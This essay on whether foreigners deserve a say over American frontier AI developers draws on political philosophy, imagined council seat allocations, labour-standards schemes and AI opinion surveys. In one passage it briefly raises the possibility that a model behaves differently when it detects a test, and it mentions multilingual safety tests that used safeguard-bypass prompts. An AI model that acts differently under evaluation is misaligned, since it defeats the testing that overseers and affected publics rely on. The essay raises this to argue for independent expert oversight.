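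Brighouse and Fleurbaey add a refinement for people who think a gain matters more when it goes to someone badly off. They pass each score through a function f that flattens as it rises, such as a square root. The labeller's weight becomes √25 − √16 = 1, and each user's becomes √84 − √81, or about 0.17. If I(x) is a person's score under option x, the weighted vote prefers x to y exactly when the sum of f(I(x)) over everyone is larger than the sum of f(I(y)). This follows because the votes for x add up to its supporters' gains in f(I), and the votes against add up to its opponents' losses. The weighting also prevents cycles in which majorities prefer A to B, B to C and C to A. The result assumes that people vote for their own interests.

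This view handles the three cases better than one based on coercion does. In a vote on tests for pathogen risks, the farmer's life is at stake just as a Californian's is, so the two should have about the same power. In a vote on labelling quotas, the worker should have a great deal of power and the farmer none.

Brighouse and Fleurbaey think that issues with worldwide consequences call for some kind of world government. But weighting people's say by their stakes requires someone to measure those stakes, and *Proximity Principle, Adieu* warns that people will exaggerate when asked how much they have to lose. The paper favors giving everyone one vote, arguing that a parliament deals with so many subjects that people's stakes roughly even out. It doubts that this works for a body with a single purpose, such as a school board. A council that oversees one AI developer also has a single purpose,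 so it can't easily avoid measuring stakes.

### Companies that hold public power

Terry Macdonald's *Global Stakeholder Democracy* (2008) argues that public power, the kind that needs democratic control, can belong to a company or a charity as well as a state. A company or charity has this power if its decisions limit people's ability to run their own lives. In later work that Fung and Gray summarise, Macdonald considers mining and other supply chains in which governments are more beholden to companies than to their own citizens. She argues that residents should be able to bypass their government and take a direct part in regulating the company.

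The labeller is in a similar position, since Kenya's president has sided with the outsourcing firms. The shopkeeper's claim depends on how easily he can stop using the developer's model. If he can change chatbots in an afternoon, the developer has little power over him, but if his bank, his suppliers and his daughter's school all run on that model, the developer has a lot. A developer that exposes the farmer to a lethal risk he can't escape has power over him even though they have never dealt with each other.

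Laura Valentini, also in Fung and Gray's survey, thinks contribution is a better basis for a say than being affected. The Brexit referendum affected her greatly, but as a non-citizen she had no vote. She believes she was owed some influence because she had helped to sustain the country's shared institutions. The labeller could make the same argument about a model she helped to train, and perhaps so could the shopkeeper if the developer trains on his conversations, but the farmer could not.

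### Rejected suitors and a retiring conductor

In *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), Robert Nozick argues that people have no right to a say in a decision that someone else has the right to make, however much it affects them. Every version of the all-affected principle has to answer this objection. If four men propose to a woman, her choice will change all of their lives, but nobody would let the five of them vote on whom she marries. Nozick also imagines an orchestra that earns good money because Arturo Toscanini conducts it. If Toscanini retires, most of the musicians will have to take worse jobs, but they still have no right to a say in when he stops.

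Nozick's argument is persuasive against the shopkeeper's claim to a say. If the developer retires a model that he likes, he is in the same position as the musicians, and it would be decent to warn him first. The labeller can demand whatever her contract and labour law entitle her to, but Nozick would give her no vote on whether the work stays in Nairobi.

The objection is much weaker against the farmer's claim, because it depends on the developer having the right to decide alone, which is the point in dispute. A woman who turns down a proposal doesn't put the suitor's life at risk. Nozick thought people had strong rights against physical harm, and he spent a chapter on activities that only risk causing it. But his view supports a right not to be harmed or to be compensated, not a right to vote.

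Nick Bostrom, Allan Dafoe and Carrick Flynn apply a similar idea to AI in "Public Policy and Superintelligent AI" (2020). They argue that everyone should get a share of the benefits of superintelligence because building it would expose everyone to some of the risk. But a promised share is worth nothing to a farmer who dies in a resulting accident. He might have refused the exchange if offered it, and he can refuse only if he has some power before the developer acts.

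Two other objections concern who already has that power. In "Against 'Democratizing AI'" (2023), the philosopher Johannes Himmelreich argues, among other things, that wider participation is redundant because democratic governments can already regulate AI. That is a fair answer to a Californian but a poor one to the farmer, who elects no government with much power over the developer. Anna Stilz, another contributor to the debate that Fung and Gray survey, worries that giving outsiders votes would damage self-determination, because people who share political values should be able to govern themselves by those values. Her objection has more force against letting Bolivians write California's labour law than against giving them a say over a danger that reaches them from California.

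| View | Data worker in Nairobi | Shopkeeper in Pune | Farmer in Bolivia |
|---|---|---|---|
| All-affected (Goodin, 2007) | A vote on everything | A vote on everything | A vote on everything |
| Coercion | A vote in Kenya, not over the developer | Doubtful, and only over US government orders | Nothing |
| Proportional stakes | A large say on data work | Some say on the product and access to it | An equal say on catastrophic risk |
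| Public power | A direct say on her conditions | More say the harder it is to switch | A say on the dangers he faces |
| Nozick | What her contract and the law provide | Freedom to leave | A right not to be harmed, but no vote |

### Twenty seats

Suppose a council of 20 people oversees one American developer. The table divides the council's seats between countries under four rules, rounding to whole seats. The United States has about 4.2% of the world's people, India 17.8% and Kenya 0.7%. The shares of users (20% American, 15% Indian, 1% Kenyan) and data workers (10% American, 25% Indian, 10% Kenyan) are assumed, because no developer publishes them. The assumed American share of users fits the White House's statement that more than three quarters of people on the leading American platforms are abroad.

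| Rule for dividing the seats | United States | India | Kenya | Everyone else |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Citizenship of the home state | 20 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| World population | 1 | 4 | 0 | 15 |
| Users (assumed) | 4 | 3 | 0 | 13 |
| Data workers (assumed) | 2 | 5 | 2 | 11 |

Replacing citizenship with any of the other three rules cuts the American share from 100% to between 5% and 20%. The choice among those three matters much less to Americans. Even if Americans were 40% of users, twice the assumed share, they would have eight seats and could lose every vote. This helps explain why American legislators would resist all three rules, and why a principle that seems mild in discussion is so hard to put into law.

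The choice of rule matters more to Kenya, which gets two seats if the council counts data workers and none if it counts people or users. The result also depends on how the council measures data workers' contribution. Suppose it used pay, and Americans earned $40 an hour and everyone else $2 (both assumed) for the same number of hours. Americans, a tenth of the workforce, would then receive 69% of the wages and 14 of the 20 seats. Specialists such as doctors would outvote the people who label violent text, although the labellers probably suffer more from the work.

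Bolivia never gets its own seat. Under the population rule, each seat represents about 415 million people, and Bolivia has fewer than 13 million, so the farmer would share a delegate with most of South America. Under the users' rule, he would have no claim to a delegate because he doesn't use the product.

A council could avoid some of this by drawing its members at random. In "Big Tech, Algorithmic Power, and Democratic Control" (2024), Uğur Aytaç proposes boards of randomly chosen citizens to control the algorithms of large online platforms. A worldwide draw would give the farmer the same small chance of a seat as anyone in San Francisco. It would also put an average of one American on the board, so the political problem would remain.

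### Rights that fall short of a vote

A vote is only one way to influence a decision, and for most foreigners it is the least likely. Grant and Keohane list seven kinds of accountability that already operate in world politics without a global electorate:

- hierarchical, where a superior can dismiss or demote an official;
- supervisory, where one organisation oversees another, as states oversee the World Bank;
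- fiscal, where a funder can withhold money;
- legal, where a court can impose a penalty;
- market, where investors or customers can leave;
- peer, where similar organisations can refuse to cooperate;
- reputational, where the public can think worse of somebody.

The people who run, fund and supervise a frontier developer are mostly in its home state. Grant and Keohane found in 2005 that markets and reputation were the main checks on firms operating abroad, and that shareholders seldom mind profits that come at outsiders' expense. The shopkeeper can cancel his subscription, and the farmer can think badly of the company. The labeller can also go to court, as the moderators suing Meta have done.

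All seven mechanisms work after the fact, which Grant and Keohane treat as part of the definition of accountability. They contrast it with checks and balances, which can stop an action before it happens. The prospect of punishment can still deter a company, but only up to a point, since no court can take more than the company owns. If a developer worth $1 trillion caused a pandemic that killed ten million people (both figures assumed), its entire value would come to $100,000 for each death, with nothing left for the survivors. A right to sue later is useful to the shopkeeper and the labeller, but the farmer needs protection that works before the model is released.

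*Remedying Disregard in Global Regulatory Governance* (Stewart 2014) is about people in roughly the farmer's position. Stewart argues that specialised global regulators have a built-in tendency to attend to powerful states and organised industries and neglect everybody else, which he calls "disregard". Some of the remedies don't require votes. A regulator can publish its reasons, let outsiders submit evidence and arguments before it decides, and allow a separate body to review the decision.

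An example in Stewart's notes suggests that giving people reasons for a decision and a way to have it reviewed can matter a good deal. After the attacks of September 2001, the United States and the UN Security Council put al-Barakaat, a Somali money-transfer company, on a terrorism blacklist. It was the largest employer in Somalia, and tens of thousands of people there lost access to money from relatives abroad. Sweden petitioned on behalf of two Swedish citizens on the list and eventually got them removed. Lawsuits later helped establish a rule that anyone the council lists must receive a summary of the reasons. The rule does not cover the families who depended on the listed people and companies, just as the shopkeeper in Pune received nothing when Anthropic received a letter in June 2026.

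Seth Lazar, a philosopher who works on AI, argues in "Legitimacy, Authority, and Democratic Duties of Explanation" (2024) that those who use computers to govern people owe explanations to the political community as a whole, so that it can judge whether their power is legitimate. It isn't obvious which community that would be for a frontier developer. If it is Americans alone, the developer would still owe the farmer no explanation.

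Inviting public comments is less valuable if only well-prepared groups respond. When the Basel Committee, which writes standards for banks, began inviting comments on its drafts, Stewart notes that some community groups responded but most comments came from academics and large industry groups. An American AI agency that invited comments from the whole world would probably have the same problem, hearing more from law firms in Brussels than from people in the Andes.

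Formal votes have a similar weakness. The Forest Stewardship Council, which certifies timber, has separate chambers for environmental, social and economic members, and splits the votes in each equally between rich and poor countries. A study that Stewart cites found that its standards still favoured rich countries, partly because some members from poor countries lacked the resources to influence decisions. Stewart also thinks it politically unthinkable that a national legislature would give foreign states and firms a deciding role in one of its own agencies, and the 20 seats are evidence that he is right.

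### Which rights the arguments support

Giving affected people reasons and a hearing has the widest support. Both requirements follow from proportional stakes and from Macdonald's account of public power. Benvenisti's trustee argument requires a government to hear foreigners, though the government still makes the decision. Stilz allows that people affected by a decision may sometimes be entitled to a voice. Nozick would deny that outsiders have a right to reasons or a hearing when a company is only managing its own property, but he would have to reconsider if the company put strangers in danger.

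The arguments support a stronger claim for the data worker, who contributes to the model, has a large stake in how the work is organised, and has little power to bargain over it. Thomas Christiano, in the same debate, observes that markets tend to give the least bargaining power to whoever needs the deal most. Together these points support giving her and the other people who do the work a binding vote on pay, quotas and exposure to disturbing material. They don't support a vote on whether the developer may release its next model, beyond the one she would share with the rest of humanity.

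The shopkeeper has a good claim to be given notice, an explanation and an appeal before he loses something his business relies on. He doesn't need a vote as long as he can switch to another company's model. He might need one if every usable model came from two or three companies, and those companies would then be hard to distinguish from a public utility.

The farmer has no contract or account with the developer and played no part in training the model, so he has no right to a say on the views that require a relationship with the developer. But he can't opt out of a catastrophe, nobody has asked for his consent, and no payment afterwards could compensate him. If anyone outside the United States has a right to a vote on catastrophic risk, he does, though the vote should cover only matters such as which tests a model must pass before release. His share of a council seat would be about one 415-millionth,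 so an independent test that he had no vote on would probably protect him better.

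## How well stand-ins represent distant people

The farmer in Bolivia would then have to trust whoever ran the test. He couldn't replace them, and he might never learn if they did it badly. Frontier AI is too new for anyone to know how often that would happen. But consumers and campaigners in rich countries have spent more than thirty years trying to protect distant workers and farmers, and researchers have studied how well they did it.

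*Accountability-by-proxy in transnational non-state governance* (2012), by the political scientists Mathias Koenig-Archibugi and Kate Macdonald, distinguishes two ways of holding the managers of such schemes to account. In beneficiary accountability, the workers or farmers do it themselves. In proxy accountability, consumers and activists do it on their behalf, much like Rubenstein's surrogates. The article reports that most labour-rights schemes rely on proxies to some extent. It argues that the mix of the two affects which policies managers choose, and that this helps explain why the people a policy is meant to help sometimes don't want it. Shoppers can easily understand a label promising that no child made a carpet, but it is hard to explain a weaver's household budget to them on a label.

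Studies of regulation usually describe regulators, the firms they regulate, and intermediaries such as auditors. Koenig-Archibugi and Macdonald (2017), in *The role of beneficiaries in transnational regulatory processes*, add a separate group, the people the rules are supposed to protect, and conclude that it matters whether and how a scheme includes them. They draw mainly on three schemes for carpets, clothing, and crops such as coffee.

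### What carpet weavers' families wanted

Rugmark, now called GoodWeave, was one of the earliest private schemes to regulate working conditions in poorer countries' export industries. It aimed to end child labour in carpet-making in India, Pakistan and Nepal, but had no clear process for asking children or their parents what kind of programme would help them.

Parents in India's carpet belt wanted free schools where the teachers turned up and didn't discriminate against poor or low-caste children. They also wanted food, clothes, shoes and books for the pupils. Many parents doubted or opposed the ban on child labour and the inspections that enforced it. Inspections and running costs used up about half of what Rugmark's Indian branch earned from licences, which left the rest for schools and similar projects. If parents had controlled the budget, they would probably have spent more of it on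 schools and on replacing the wages children had stopped earning.

This doesn't prove that the ban was wrong. A parent who needs a child's wages is also a stand-in for the child, and has a personal interest in the child working. But Rugmark could have kept the ban and still learned from parents that a school without a teacher was a poor substitute for a wage. An American group that persuaded a developer to stop sending violent text to labellers could make a similar mistake if it never asked how the labellers would replace the income.

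### How coffee farmers raised their own price

Fairtrade guarantees certified farmers a minimum price. In 2006, farmers' representatives held four of the twelve seats on the board of Fairtrade's international body, and the minimum price for coffee had barely changed since 1988. CLAC, a network of small producers in Latin America and the Caribbean, asked the researcher Christopher Bacon to estimate the cost of growing coffee sustainably. His paper *Who decides what is fair in fair trade?* describes what the farmers did with the estimate.

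CLAC proposed raising the guaranteed price, including a premium for community projects, from $1.26 a pound to $1.36 and then $1.41. The board rejected the proposal at first, saying that a lower committee should decide prices. Several board members from the labelling organisations in consuming countries apparently feared that a higher price would drive away large companies that had recently joined. CLAC's president, Raúl del Aguila, who also sat on the board, argued that it should make such a basic decision itself. Meanwhile, fair-trade companies and development charities lobbied the other members. In March 2007 Fairtrade announced a rise to $1.31 that year and $1.35 in 2008.

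Four seats out of twelve weren't enough to win a vote, but they let a farmer challenge the refusal in the boardroom. Sympathetic outsiders, most of them from rich countries, helped win over the rest of the board, so the episode supports combining seats with stand-ins more than it supports either alone. The gain was also modest. Bacon calculates that inflation had cut the price's real value by 41% since 1988, and that the price would have had to reach $2.29 a pound to keep up. CLAC had no full-time professional with the skills its work required, while a national labelling organisation could have more than 60 staff.

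Farmers have gained a good deal of formal power since then. Before the rules changed in 2013, they had three of the 22 votes at Fairtrade's annual assembly, according to Fruitnet, a trade publication. Fairtrade International (2013) then announced that they would have half. Fairtrade International's *Constitution of the Association* (2023) keeps the even split and requires 75% of the votes for any amendment, so producers voting together can veto an attempt to take their power away. IISD (2023), a research institute, reviewed bodies that set sustainability standards and found that producers with seats often had votes but rarely a veto.

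The board is less balanced than the assembly. The 2023 constitution called for equal numbers of members nominated by producers and by national organisations, with at least three independents. Fairtrade International's *Driving change forward* explains that a Supervisory Board took over after a vote in June 2025, with an independent chair and one vice-chair each from the producers and the national organisations. Fairtrade International's *How we are governed* lists three members nominated by producers, four nominated by national organisations and three independents. None of the producer nominees comes from CLAC, the network that won the price rise, though a vacancy may explain that.

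A producers' seat doesn't necessarily go to a poor farmer, either. One nominee is a director at an Egyptian company that grows and exports crops, and another is a Zambian banker who also grows sugar cane. They may be excellent advocates, but a cotton picker depends on someone else to speak for her. *Fairtrade governance and producer voices* notes that relatively little is known about how the governance changes have affected individual farmers.

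Still, the people who first ran Fairtrade did share their power, though they only gave producers half the votes 16 years after the international body was founded. Raynolds (2017) uses these reforms to challenge the idea that schemes founded to empower people always drift towards controlling them. The reforms also count against the argument that early seat-holders will entrench themselves.

### Who noticed the attacks on unions

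The Fair Labor Association fits the entrenchment argument better. In 1996 President Clinton's administration brought clothing companies, American unions and charities together to agree on rules for factories. The unions wanted a living wage and inspections free of company influence. When the talks stalled, the companies made a deal with the more moderate charities, and the unions and several other charities walked out. The association opened in 1999 with six company seats and six charity seats. Changing its code required a supermajority, so the companies could permanently block the unions' demands.

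Workers in the factories had few formal ways to influence the association, and many didn't know it existed. The association has since grown broader. The Fair Labor Association's *2024 Annual Report* (2025) counts 19 civil-society groups and unions alongside 51 companies and 133 universities. The Fair Labor Association's *Annual Report 2025* (2026) reports work in 33 countries that year.

*Corporate Social Responsibility and Freedom of Association Rights* (Anner, 2012) examined what the association's inspectors noticed in its first decade. Companies funded well over half of its budget. Anner reasoned that the companies would improve their reputations if inspectors caught unpaid wages or blocked fire exits, but would lose control over their suppliers if workers organised. Anner therefore expected inspectors to find fewer violations of freedom of association, which covers the rights to form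 a union, bargain collectively and strike.

To test this, Anner read all 805 factory audits that the association had published for 2002 to 2010 and sorted the 14,401 violations in them by type. The association also let workers and other outsiders file complaints about serious or persistent violations. It had investigated 19 of these complaints, and Anner sorted the violations in them the same way.

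| | Audits | Complaints |
|---|---|---|
| Number | 805 | 19 |
| How the association came to investigate | Random sample of member companies' suppliers | Somebody complained and the association accepted the case |
| Share concerning health and safety | 40% | 13% |
| Share concerning freedom of association | 5% | 32% |

The gap between 5% and 32% exaggerates what the auditors missed. Workers usually need a union or a campaigning group behind them to file a complaint, so complaints tend to come from factories that have a union for the employer to attack. Central America and the Caribbean, which have a long history of cross-border campaigning, produced 58% of the accepted complaints. China produced three and Vietnam none, although the two countries came to have more than half of the suppliers' workers. Even if the auditors had missed nothing, the complaints would probably contain a larger share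 of union cases than the audits' findings.

The two columns may also count slightly different things. *Why Corporate Social Responsibility Programs are No Substitute for Workers' Rights* (Anner, 2013) describes the complaint figure as a share of what workers and their representatives alleged, whereas the audit figure counts what inspectors found.

Shares also don't show the totals. Inspectors using a checklist found about 18 violations per factory, and because many were safety problems, every other kind made up a smaller share. Violations of freedom of association were 5 per cent of the 14,401 found, or about 720. The 19 complaints would have needed an average of 38 such violations each to match that total.

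Some of Anner's other evidence doesn't depend on the complaints. Auditors found no violations of freedom of association in Guatemala in the whole period, though two independent sets of expert scores put it among the worst countries for labour rights. Across all countries, the audit results correlated with the two sets of scores at only 0.16 and 0.31, where 1 is perfect agreement, while the two sets correlated with each other at 0.63.

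The most useful comparison comes from a factory in Honduras where different investigators looked at the same events. In October 2008 Russell Athletic announced it would close the factory after contract talks with its union broke down. Auditors working for the association found no firm proof of hostility to the union. They had held group interviews, many of them inside the factory, and for part of the time a manager stood outside the door. After unions and campaigners objected, the association brought in Adrian Goldin, a consultant to the International Labour Organization. He gave much more weight to workers' testimony and concluded that the union was a significant reason for the closure.

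The association still accepted the company's explanation. Then about 110 universities, under pressure from student activists, cancelled their contracts with Russell or let them lapse. The association reversed its ruling, and Russell reopened the factory and recognised the union.

The students were stand-ins too, and most of them lived as far from Honduras as the association's staff. Unlike the staff, they had listened to the workers and didn't need Russell's money. The Worker Rights Consortium, which American students, charities and unions set up as a rival to the association, works in a similar way. It invites workers to complain, investigates and publishes the factory's name. Anner found that the consortium was six times as likely as the association to find violations of freedom of association. However, it too went where workers had complained, and it made only 56 inspections in the period.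 The consortium differs from the association in both its backers and its method, so we can't tell from this comparison which matters more.

Anner argues that auditors found few violations of freedom of association because companies didn't want stronger unions. By the association's own count, suppliers at least partly corrected only 38.5% of the violations of freedom of association that it found, compared with an average of 72% for other violations. But Human Rights Watch cites a later analysis of 21,041 audits from 2011 to 2017, which contained few findings on freedom of association, child labour, forced labour or harassment. Companies have every reason to want to know about child labour in their factories, so reluctance can't fully explain the missing findings. An inspector who visits for a day or two will probably also miss whatever an employer takes care to hide.

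Both explanations fit the wider research. Graz, Sobrino Piazza and Walter report in *Labour Standards in Global Production Networks* that private schemes may improve benefits, hours and safety, but not necessarily workers' rights to organise and bargain.

### What carries over to AI

The findings about money probably apply to AI oversight too. If developers paid for an oversight body and could leave it, its staff would have reason to focus on failures that embarrass developers, such as a chatbot that harms children. They would have less reason to ask whether labellers may form a union or whether a user in Pune can appeal against losing access. A law could remove part of this problem, because developers couldn't opt out of it.

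The case for relying on complaints applies to AI only when people can see the harm. A garment worker knows that her employer sacked the woman who was organising a union, and a nurse in Durban can recognise a wrong dose in a chatbot's Zulu answer. But the nurse could use that chatbot for a year without learning whether it would help somebody design a pathogen, or whether it behaves differently when it detects a test. Few people anywhere can judge these things, and local knowledge doesn't help. For hidden dangers, an expert stand-in with access to the model will do better than a delegate without access, provided that the expert is independent of the developer.

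Even visible harms can be hard to trace to a developer. A garment worker can read the brand on the label she sews in, but someone in Dhaka whose loan application fails may not know that a model was involved, or which company made it. A complaints system for AI would therefore miss more harms than one for factories does. Complaints also usually follow harm, so the system would act too late to prevent a pandemic.

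### Acting only when asked

The Clean Clothes Campaign, an alliance of unions and charities, combines distant pressure with workers' own judgment through urgent appeals, a system it has run since the mid-1990s. Workers start an appeal themselves by working with a local union or charity to describe what their employer has done and ask for help. The campaign can then write to the brands that buy from the factory, and go public if the brands do nothing.

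This answers part of Rubenstein's objection to stand-ins, because the workers who send an appeal have decided for themselves that something is wrong and that they want outsiders involved. American groups with seats overseeing AI developers could adopt a similar procedure:

1. A hospital, union or consumer group abroad sends an appeal with its evidence, such as a set of Zulu conversations in which a chatbot gave the wrong dose.
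2. The American group has a fixed time, perhaps two weeks, to check the evidence and agree with the sender on what to demand.
3. The group takes the demand to the developer. If the developer refuses, the group goes to a regulator or a court, using whatever rights come with its seat.
4. The group may not publicise or settle the case without the sender's consent, and the sender may withdraw the appeal or take it to a rival group.

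The rule on publicity matters most to people who could lose their jobs because of publicity. For example, data labellers in Nairobi might want a developer to lower their quotas, but publicity could give the developer a reason to move the contract to Manila.

Kenyan data workers already have organisations that could send appeals, but workers in many other countries don't. Without a correction, the American groups would receive many appeals from Kenya and none from the Andes, just as the Fair Labor Association received complaints from Central America but none from Vietnam. The groups could publish where appeals come from and spend part of their testing budget on places that send none. If a year passed without an appeal from Bolivia, for example, they could hire Quechua speakers to check the medical advice AI models give there.

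Hidden dangers need a different rule, because people can't ask for help with a danger they don't know about. An American group shouldn't have to wait for a request from Durban before testing whether a model could help make a pathogen.

A sender's consent also covers only the sender. Suppose the hospital in Durban asked for the chatbot to be withdrawn from South Africa until the developer had fixed the doses. Rural clinics that used it safely in English would lose it too, though they had made no request. The American group would have to hear from those clinics as well before it demanded a withdrawal.

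## Whether foreign publics want different things, and whether their governments speak for them

The Durban hospital and the rural clinics disagree about one chatbot in one country. If people in different countries disagree about AI this sharply, they will need their own representatives. An American group could act for everyone if they want much the same things from oversight, and it would then matter less who held the seats.

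Surveys suggest that people in different countries have fairly similar worries about AI but trust very different regulators. Pollsters have hardly ever asked people outside the United States what powers they want over American developers.

### Whom people trust to regulate AI

The Pew Research Center, an American polling organisation, surveyed 28,333 adults in 24 countries and 3,605 more in the United States between January and April 2025 (Poushter, Fagan and Corichi, *How People Around the World View AI*, 2025). In ten of the 24 countries, including India, Kenya and Nigeria, it interviewed people face to face, so the samples should include many who have never used a chatbot.

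Pew asked people whether they trusted each of four possible regulators, including their own country, to deal effectively with the use of AI. The percentages in the table are medians, so about half of the countries fall above each figure and half below.

| Regulator | Trust | Distrust | Where trust was high or low |
|---|---|---|---|
| Own country | 55% | 32% | 89% in India; 22% in Greece |
| European Union | 53% | 34% | About seven in ten in Germany and the Netherlands; roughly a third or fewer in Mexico, Argentina and Brazil |
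| United States | 37% | 48% | Six in ten or more in Nigeria, Israel, India and Kenya; low in most of Europe |
| China | 27% | 60% | More trust than distrust in Kenya, Nigeria, South Africa and Indonesia; 7% in Japan |

Nigerians, Indians and Kenyans were more likely than Americans (44%) to trust the United States to regulate AI. Supporters of American oversight could fairly cite this, but Nigerians and Kenyans also tended to trust the EU and China, so they may simply think well of foreign powers. Trust in a regulator also depended heavily on whether people liked the country. In Turkey, 57% of those with a favourable view of the United States trusted it to regulate AI, compared with 12% of those with an unfavourable view. The interviews ended more than a year before the US government cut foreigners off from Fable 5, and that decision may have changed some minds in Nigeria and India.

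India's 89% also warrants caution, because fewer than half of Indians had heard even a little about AI. Many respondents there were presumably judging their government in general. In most of the countries, supporters of the governing party were more likely to trust their country to regulate AI.

The question was also about the *use* of AI, which a government can already regulate at home. Kratsios, who rejects global governance, would agree that India should decide how Indians use a model. An Indian who trusts the Indian government to regulate use does not necessarily want it to have a say over a training run in San Francisco.

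People within a country also disagree. In the Netherlands, 85% of people on the left and 61% of those on the right trusted the EU to regulate AI. In Nigeria, 82% of adults under 35 trusted the United States to do so, compared with 65% of those aged 50 and over. A single Nigerian delegate could not express both views, however the country chose that person.

Nicole Gillespie and colleagues at the University of Melbourne, working with the accounting firm KPMG, came closer to asking what people want. They surveyed about 48,000 people in 47 countries for *Trust, Attitudes and Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2025), and 70% thought AI needed regulation. This is good evidence that people across these countries widely want rules, but not that they agree on who should write them.

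### People asked as users and people asked as citizens

Anthropic has questioned more people than Pew did, but it asked Americans different questions than it asked everyone else. In one week of December 2025, it invited everyone with an account for its chatbot, Claude, to be interviewed by a version of Claude. Anthropic's *What 81,000 people want from AI* reports the results for the 80,508 people who accepted, in 159 countries and 70 languages. Claude also sorted their answers into categories.

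Unreliable answers, the economy and the loss of human autonomy were the leading worries in nearly every region. About 15% of people raised concerns about governance, such as missing laws, unclear liability or weak democratic control. The share was 19% in Oceania, 18% in North America and 12% in East Asia. In sub-Saharan Africa, 18% had no concerns, compared with 8% in North America.

People's hopes varied somewhat more. In Central and South Asia, 13% to 14% mainly wanted AI to help them learn, compared with 8% of everyone interviewed. Africans and Latin Americans were more likely than most to want help starting a business. An entrepreneur in Uganda said funding was very hard to get from there, so the only way into the market was to build technology that worked. If a regulator delayed a new model for six months, that entrepreneur might lose more than a North American who could borrow the money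 to hire staff.

Everyone in the study already used Claude, however, and found it useful enough to keep an account. Anthropic rated 67% of them as positive about AI overall, whereas a median of 16% across Pew's countries were more excited than concerned. The two measures differ, but not enough to explain such a large gap. The interviewer also asked about hopes before fears.

The sample was also very uneven. Anthropic interviewed about 23,000 people in North America, or roughly one in 17,000, and 2,000 in sub-Saharan Africa, or roughly one in 600,000. If a developer treated the interviews as a vote, North Americans would have over 30 times as many votes per person as sub-Saharan Africans.

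Anthropic questioned Americans separately as members of the public. For its Public Record survey, Anthropic (2026) had the polling company YouGov question 51,993 people aged 16 and over in November and December 2025, then weighted the answers to match the population. The sample included people who didn't use AI. They could say what they wanted from the government and the industry:

- 71% wanted the government to be involved in developing and regulating AI, including 79% of Democrats and 68% of Republicans.
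- Asked for the best ways to make AI serve humanity, 47% put legal liability for AI companies among their top three, and 29% chose independent watchdogs with real power.
- 43% trusted independent experts to make decisions about AI. Only 20% trusted the federal government, 20% trusted international bodies and 15% trusted AI companies.

Americans were no more willing to leave these decisions to the US government than to an international body. The 20% is also less than half the 44% who told Pew they trusted the United States to regulate AI. The two surveys asked different questions several months apart, and campaigners could cite whichever figure supported their case.

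People in Kenya and India were not asked the same questions. Anthropic plans to take the survey abroad, but so far it has asked its foreign users about their hopes and fears, and only Americans about what the law should do about companies like Anthropic. A user in Pune could bring up regulation with the interviewer, but had no list of institutions to choose from.

The American results give a rough idea of what Anthropic missed abroad by interviewing only users. Among Americans who used AI at work every day, 54% worried about job losses, compared with 70% of those who didn't use it. But the heaviest users, who relied on AI daily both at work and at home, supported government involvement at almost the same rate as everyone else, 74% against 71%. If people elsewhere are similar, interviews with users understate the public's fears but not its wish for regulation. People elsewhere may differ,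 though, because most Americans who avoid AI could start using it tomorrow, while many Kenyans can't afford the data.

Other international consultations have been smaller. In its 2025 survey, OpenAI asked people to rank possible answers from a model and explain their choices. It compared the rankings with its written rules for how its models should behave, then adopted some changes to the rules and rejected others. Since 2024, the Collective Intelligence Project has run Global Dialogues, each with about 1,000 people from dozens of countries, on broader subjects such as whom they trust and what part AI should play in their lives.

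These exercises give people abroad a limited chance to be consulted. But the organisers choose the questions, and a developer can ignore the answers. OpenAI asked how a model should reply to a user, but not whether it should release the model.

### Dangers that depend on language and place

Even if everyone wanted the same protection, people in different places would need different tests to get it. The government safety institutes that found safeguards somewhat weaker outside English in 2025 had tested them with thousands of translated prompts on privacy, violent and non-violent crime, intellectual property and ways to bypass safeguards. They also found that the AI systems grading the answers were less reliable in some languages, so human speakers had to check the grades. An American group without Telugu speakers could therefore run a test in Telugu and misread the result.

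In late 2024, Singapore's government gathered testers from nine Asian countries, who tried to get several models to stereotype the testers' own societies, both in English and in their own languages. Most of the biased answers were in the testers' own languages. A tester in California might not recognise a slur about a Thai region or an Indian caste, even in English.

The difference between these two findings matters for who should sit on an oversight body. Translators can put a test for bomb-making instructions into Swahili fairly easily, because the dangerous answer is the same everywhere. Translation doesn't help much with tests about insults or medical customs, because somebody local has to identify those first.

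Galdon Clavell and Magaard describe three academic audits of commercial face and speech recognition systems in India. The systems all performed well on Western test material and much worse on Indian faces and voices. Adams and colleagues found that governments recognise the need for AI in local languages but do not require developers to provide it.

Many other harms come from systems that no outsider has checked. Latin American governments run at least 234 documented algorithms, but even the researchers who compiled the list often couldn't find out which agency operated a system or whether it was still in use. Galdon Clavell and Magaard found less than a tenth that number of published audits and assessments across the whole Global South.

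One unpublished audit shows what an outsider can find. In 2019 and 2020, Galdon Clavell's organisation, Eticas, examined a model that a Latin American government used to identify at-risk children in a dataset of 3.9 million. The developers reported a score of 0.94 out of 1 for how well it ranked children by risk. But the model actually predicted whether a child would enter a programme that separated them from their family, which happened to about 3 in 1,000. The developers had chosen this outcome because it was the easiest to predict.

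Suppose the model scores 100,000 children, about 300 of whom will enter the programme, and flags the top 5%, or 5,000. By the audit's figures, it catches 73% of the 300, or 219, and misses 81. More than 95% of the flagged children would therefore not have entered the programme. Some of them may still need help, but a social worker who hears only the figure of 0.94 would probably trust the list far too much. The model also scored 16- and 17-year-olds, although the developers had left that age group out of its training.

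Rich countries have had disasters of this kind too. The Dutch tax authority, for example, falsely accused thousands of parents of fraud. But Galdon Clavell and Magaard argue that people in rich countries can fall back on other layers of scrutiny.

Better oversight of frontier developers would not have prevented those children's bad scores, but large language models are now entering the same kinds of service. Eticas assessed a platform that gives farming advice in Kenya and the Indian state of Bihar. The platform's developers had carefully checked the quality of its answers, but had no organised defence against people manipulating it through prompts. Several organisations supplied the data, models and services, and it was unclear who would be responsible if a farmer got harmful advice.

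### When the government is the operator

Eticas delivered its audit of the child-welfare model to the institutions that had commissioned it in March 2020, and they never released it. The client was a social policy ministry. If that government had a seat on an international AI body, it would speak for the families its model had scored while withholding from them what it knew about the model's faults.

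Many other governments would be in the same position. According to a foreword to the index by Adams and colleagues, fewer than one in five countries require governments to disclose their own algorithmic systems, and only 28 of the 135 have set up independent oversight bodies. Brazil's national AI plan commits about $4.25 billion through 2028, with less than half of one per cent for oversight and governance.

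Domestic groups have sometimes forced outside scrutiny of government systems. In Buenos Aires, two organisations, ODIA and CELS, challenged a facial recognition system that the city was supposed to use only to find fugitives. A court ordered experts to examine it in 2022, and they found that officials had run searches on more than 15,000 people who weren't on the fugitive list. The court ruled the system unconstitutional. In the Indian state of Telangana, Amnesty International tried to audit a system that matches people's records across government databases, but couldn't get access and published its method instead.

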